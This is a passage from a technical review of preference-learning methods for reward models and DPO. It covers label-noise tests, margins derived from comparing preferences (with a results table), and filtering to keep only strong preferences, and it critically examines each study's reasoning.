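*Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested two kinds of label noise. The first replaced labels with random choices among all seven levels. RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half (as reported earlier), and 72.2% with three quarters. With half the labels random, Reasoning fell most, from 80.4% to 61.9%, while Safety fell by only 1.9 points. But Reasoning scored 72.4% with three quarters random, so part of its drop at half may be chance.

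The second kind of noise moved labels up or down by one level, and accuracy was 84.6% even when the researchers moved every label. They credit the learned thresholds with absorbing a systematic bias, but each label was equally likely to move in either direction, so there was no consistent bias. A one-level move also can't reverse a preference, since at worst it turns "slightly better" into a tie. Any loss that relies mainly on the direction of preference might have done as well. The researchers ran the noise tests only on their own method, so the results don't show that it tolerates noise better than log loss.

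### Margins from comparisons between preferences

Annotators may agree on which response is better but mean different things by "much better". Chittepu and colleagues therefore ask which of two preferences is stronger. If the annotator says that A beats B by more than C beats D, training uses the model's current gap between C and D as the margin for A and B. With gaps Δₛ for the stronger preference and Δ_w for the weaker one, the weight on the stronger pair is

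σ(Δ_w − Δₛ).

If the stronger pair has a gap of 2 and the weaker pair has a gap of 0.5, this weight is 0.18. If the weaker pair's gap is 3 instead, the model has their order wrong and the weight is 0.73. Training treats the margin as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by shrinking or reversing the weaker preference. It also limits the margin to a fixed range and computes it from a slowly updated copy of the model, which keeps the loss stable.

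The loss can train a reward model, but the main experiments use DPO. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and used the dataset's ratings to derive the comparisons between preferences. One version paired preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger member of a pair. In the other version, every preference was the stronger member equally often. The researchers used UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback, to compare responses with those of plain DPO. The table gives percentages averaged over six runs.

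| DPO variant | Test accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 71.2 | 75.5 | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
| Margin from ratings | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Scaled by ratings | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 |
| Compared preferences, equal appearances | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 |
| Compared preferences, random pairs | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 |

The version with equal appearances ranked test pairs far more accurately than the version with random pairs, but it produced worse responses. Chittepu and colleagues found that it gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones. A reward model's overall accuracy can likewise rise while its accuracy on strong preferences falls.

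Even the fixed margin improved the win rate, although it contains no information about how strongly a response was preferred. In DPO, a margin means the model must change more from the reference model to reach the same loss, so some of the benefit of the other margins may come from pushing the model further.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences. The model trained with random pairs won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, and the one trained with margins from ratings won 56.9%, but RewardBench scores hardly differed. The method needed about 10,000 extra judgments for 5,000 preferences, and the baselines got no extra comparisons to compensate.

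Margins can also come from a reward model's own scores, as with the ten-model ensemble described earlier, but they then inherit its biases.

### Keeping only strong preferences

A trainer could discard weak preferences instead of weighting preferences by strength. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) justify this in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* by arguing that single yes-or-no labels bias the weights. If a share p of annotators would prefer the chosen response, the loss averaged over many annotators is the soft-label loss with target p. A dataset with one label per pair uses −log σ(Δ) instead, which differs from this average by (1 − p)Δ. Lin and colleagues calculate the mean squared difference and conclude that it is smallest when p is high and similar across pairs.

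A single random label picks the response fewer people prefer with probability 1 − p, but the argument depends on the recorded winner always being the one most people prefer. Compared with graded labels, these yes-or-no labels make the gradient noisier but don't bias it, as shown earlier.

The calculation also treats p and Δ as unrelated, although Lin and colleagues set p = σ(Δ). With that relation included, the squared difference is [Δ · σ(−Δ)]². This is zero at a tie, so near-ties do almost no harm by their own measure. It peaks at 0.08 near a gap of 1.3 and falls to 0.005 at a gap of 4.

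Their filter may still help because labels on close pairs are less reliable. They trained an initial reward model, sorted 512 comparisons by reward gap and had GPT-4 judge each one 12 times. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the fifth of comparisons with the widest gaps, but on fewer than 40% of the fifth with the narrowest. Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved both reinforcement learning and DPO. They also report higher "calibrated accuracy" for the reward models, but this measure applies the sigmoid to the reward gap, so it can rise simply because the gaps widen.

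The filter uses the size of the gap and ignores its sign. So if the initial model ranks a pair correctly by a gap of 4 but the label is flipped, the pair passes the filter, and log loss then gives it nearly the full weight.
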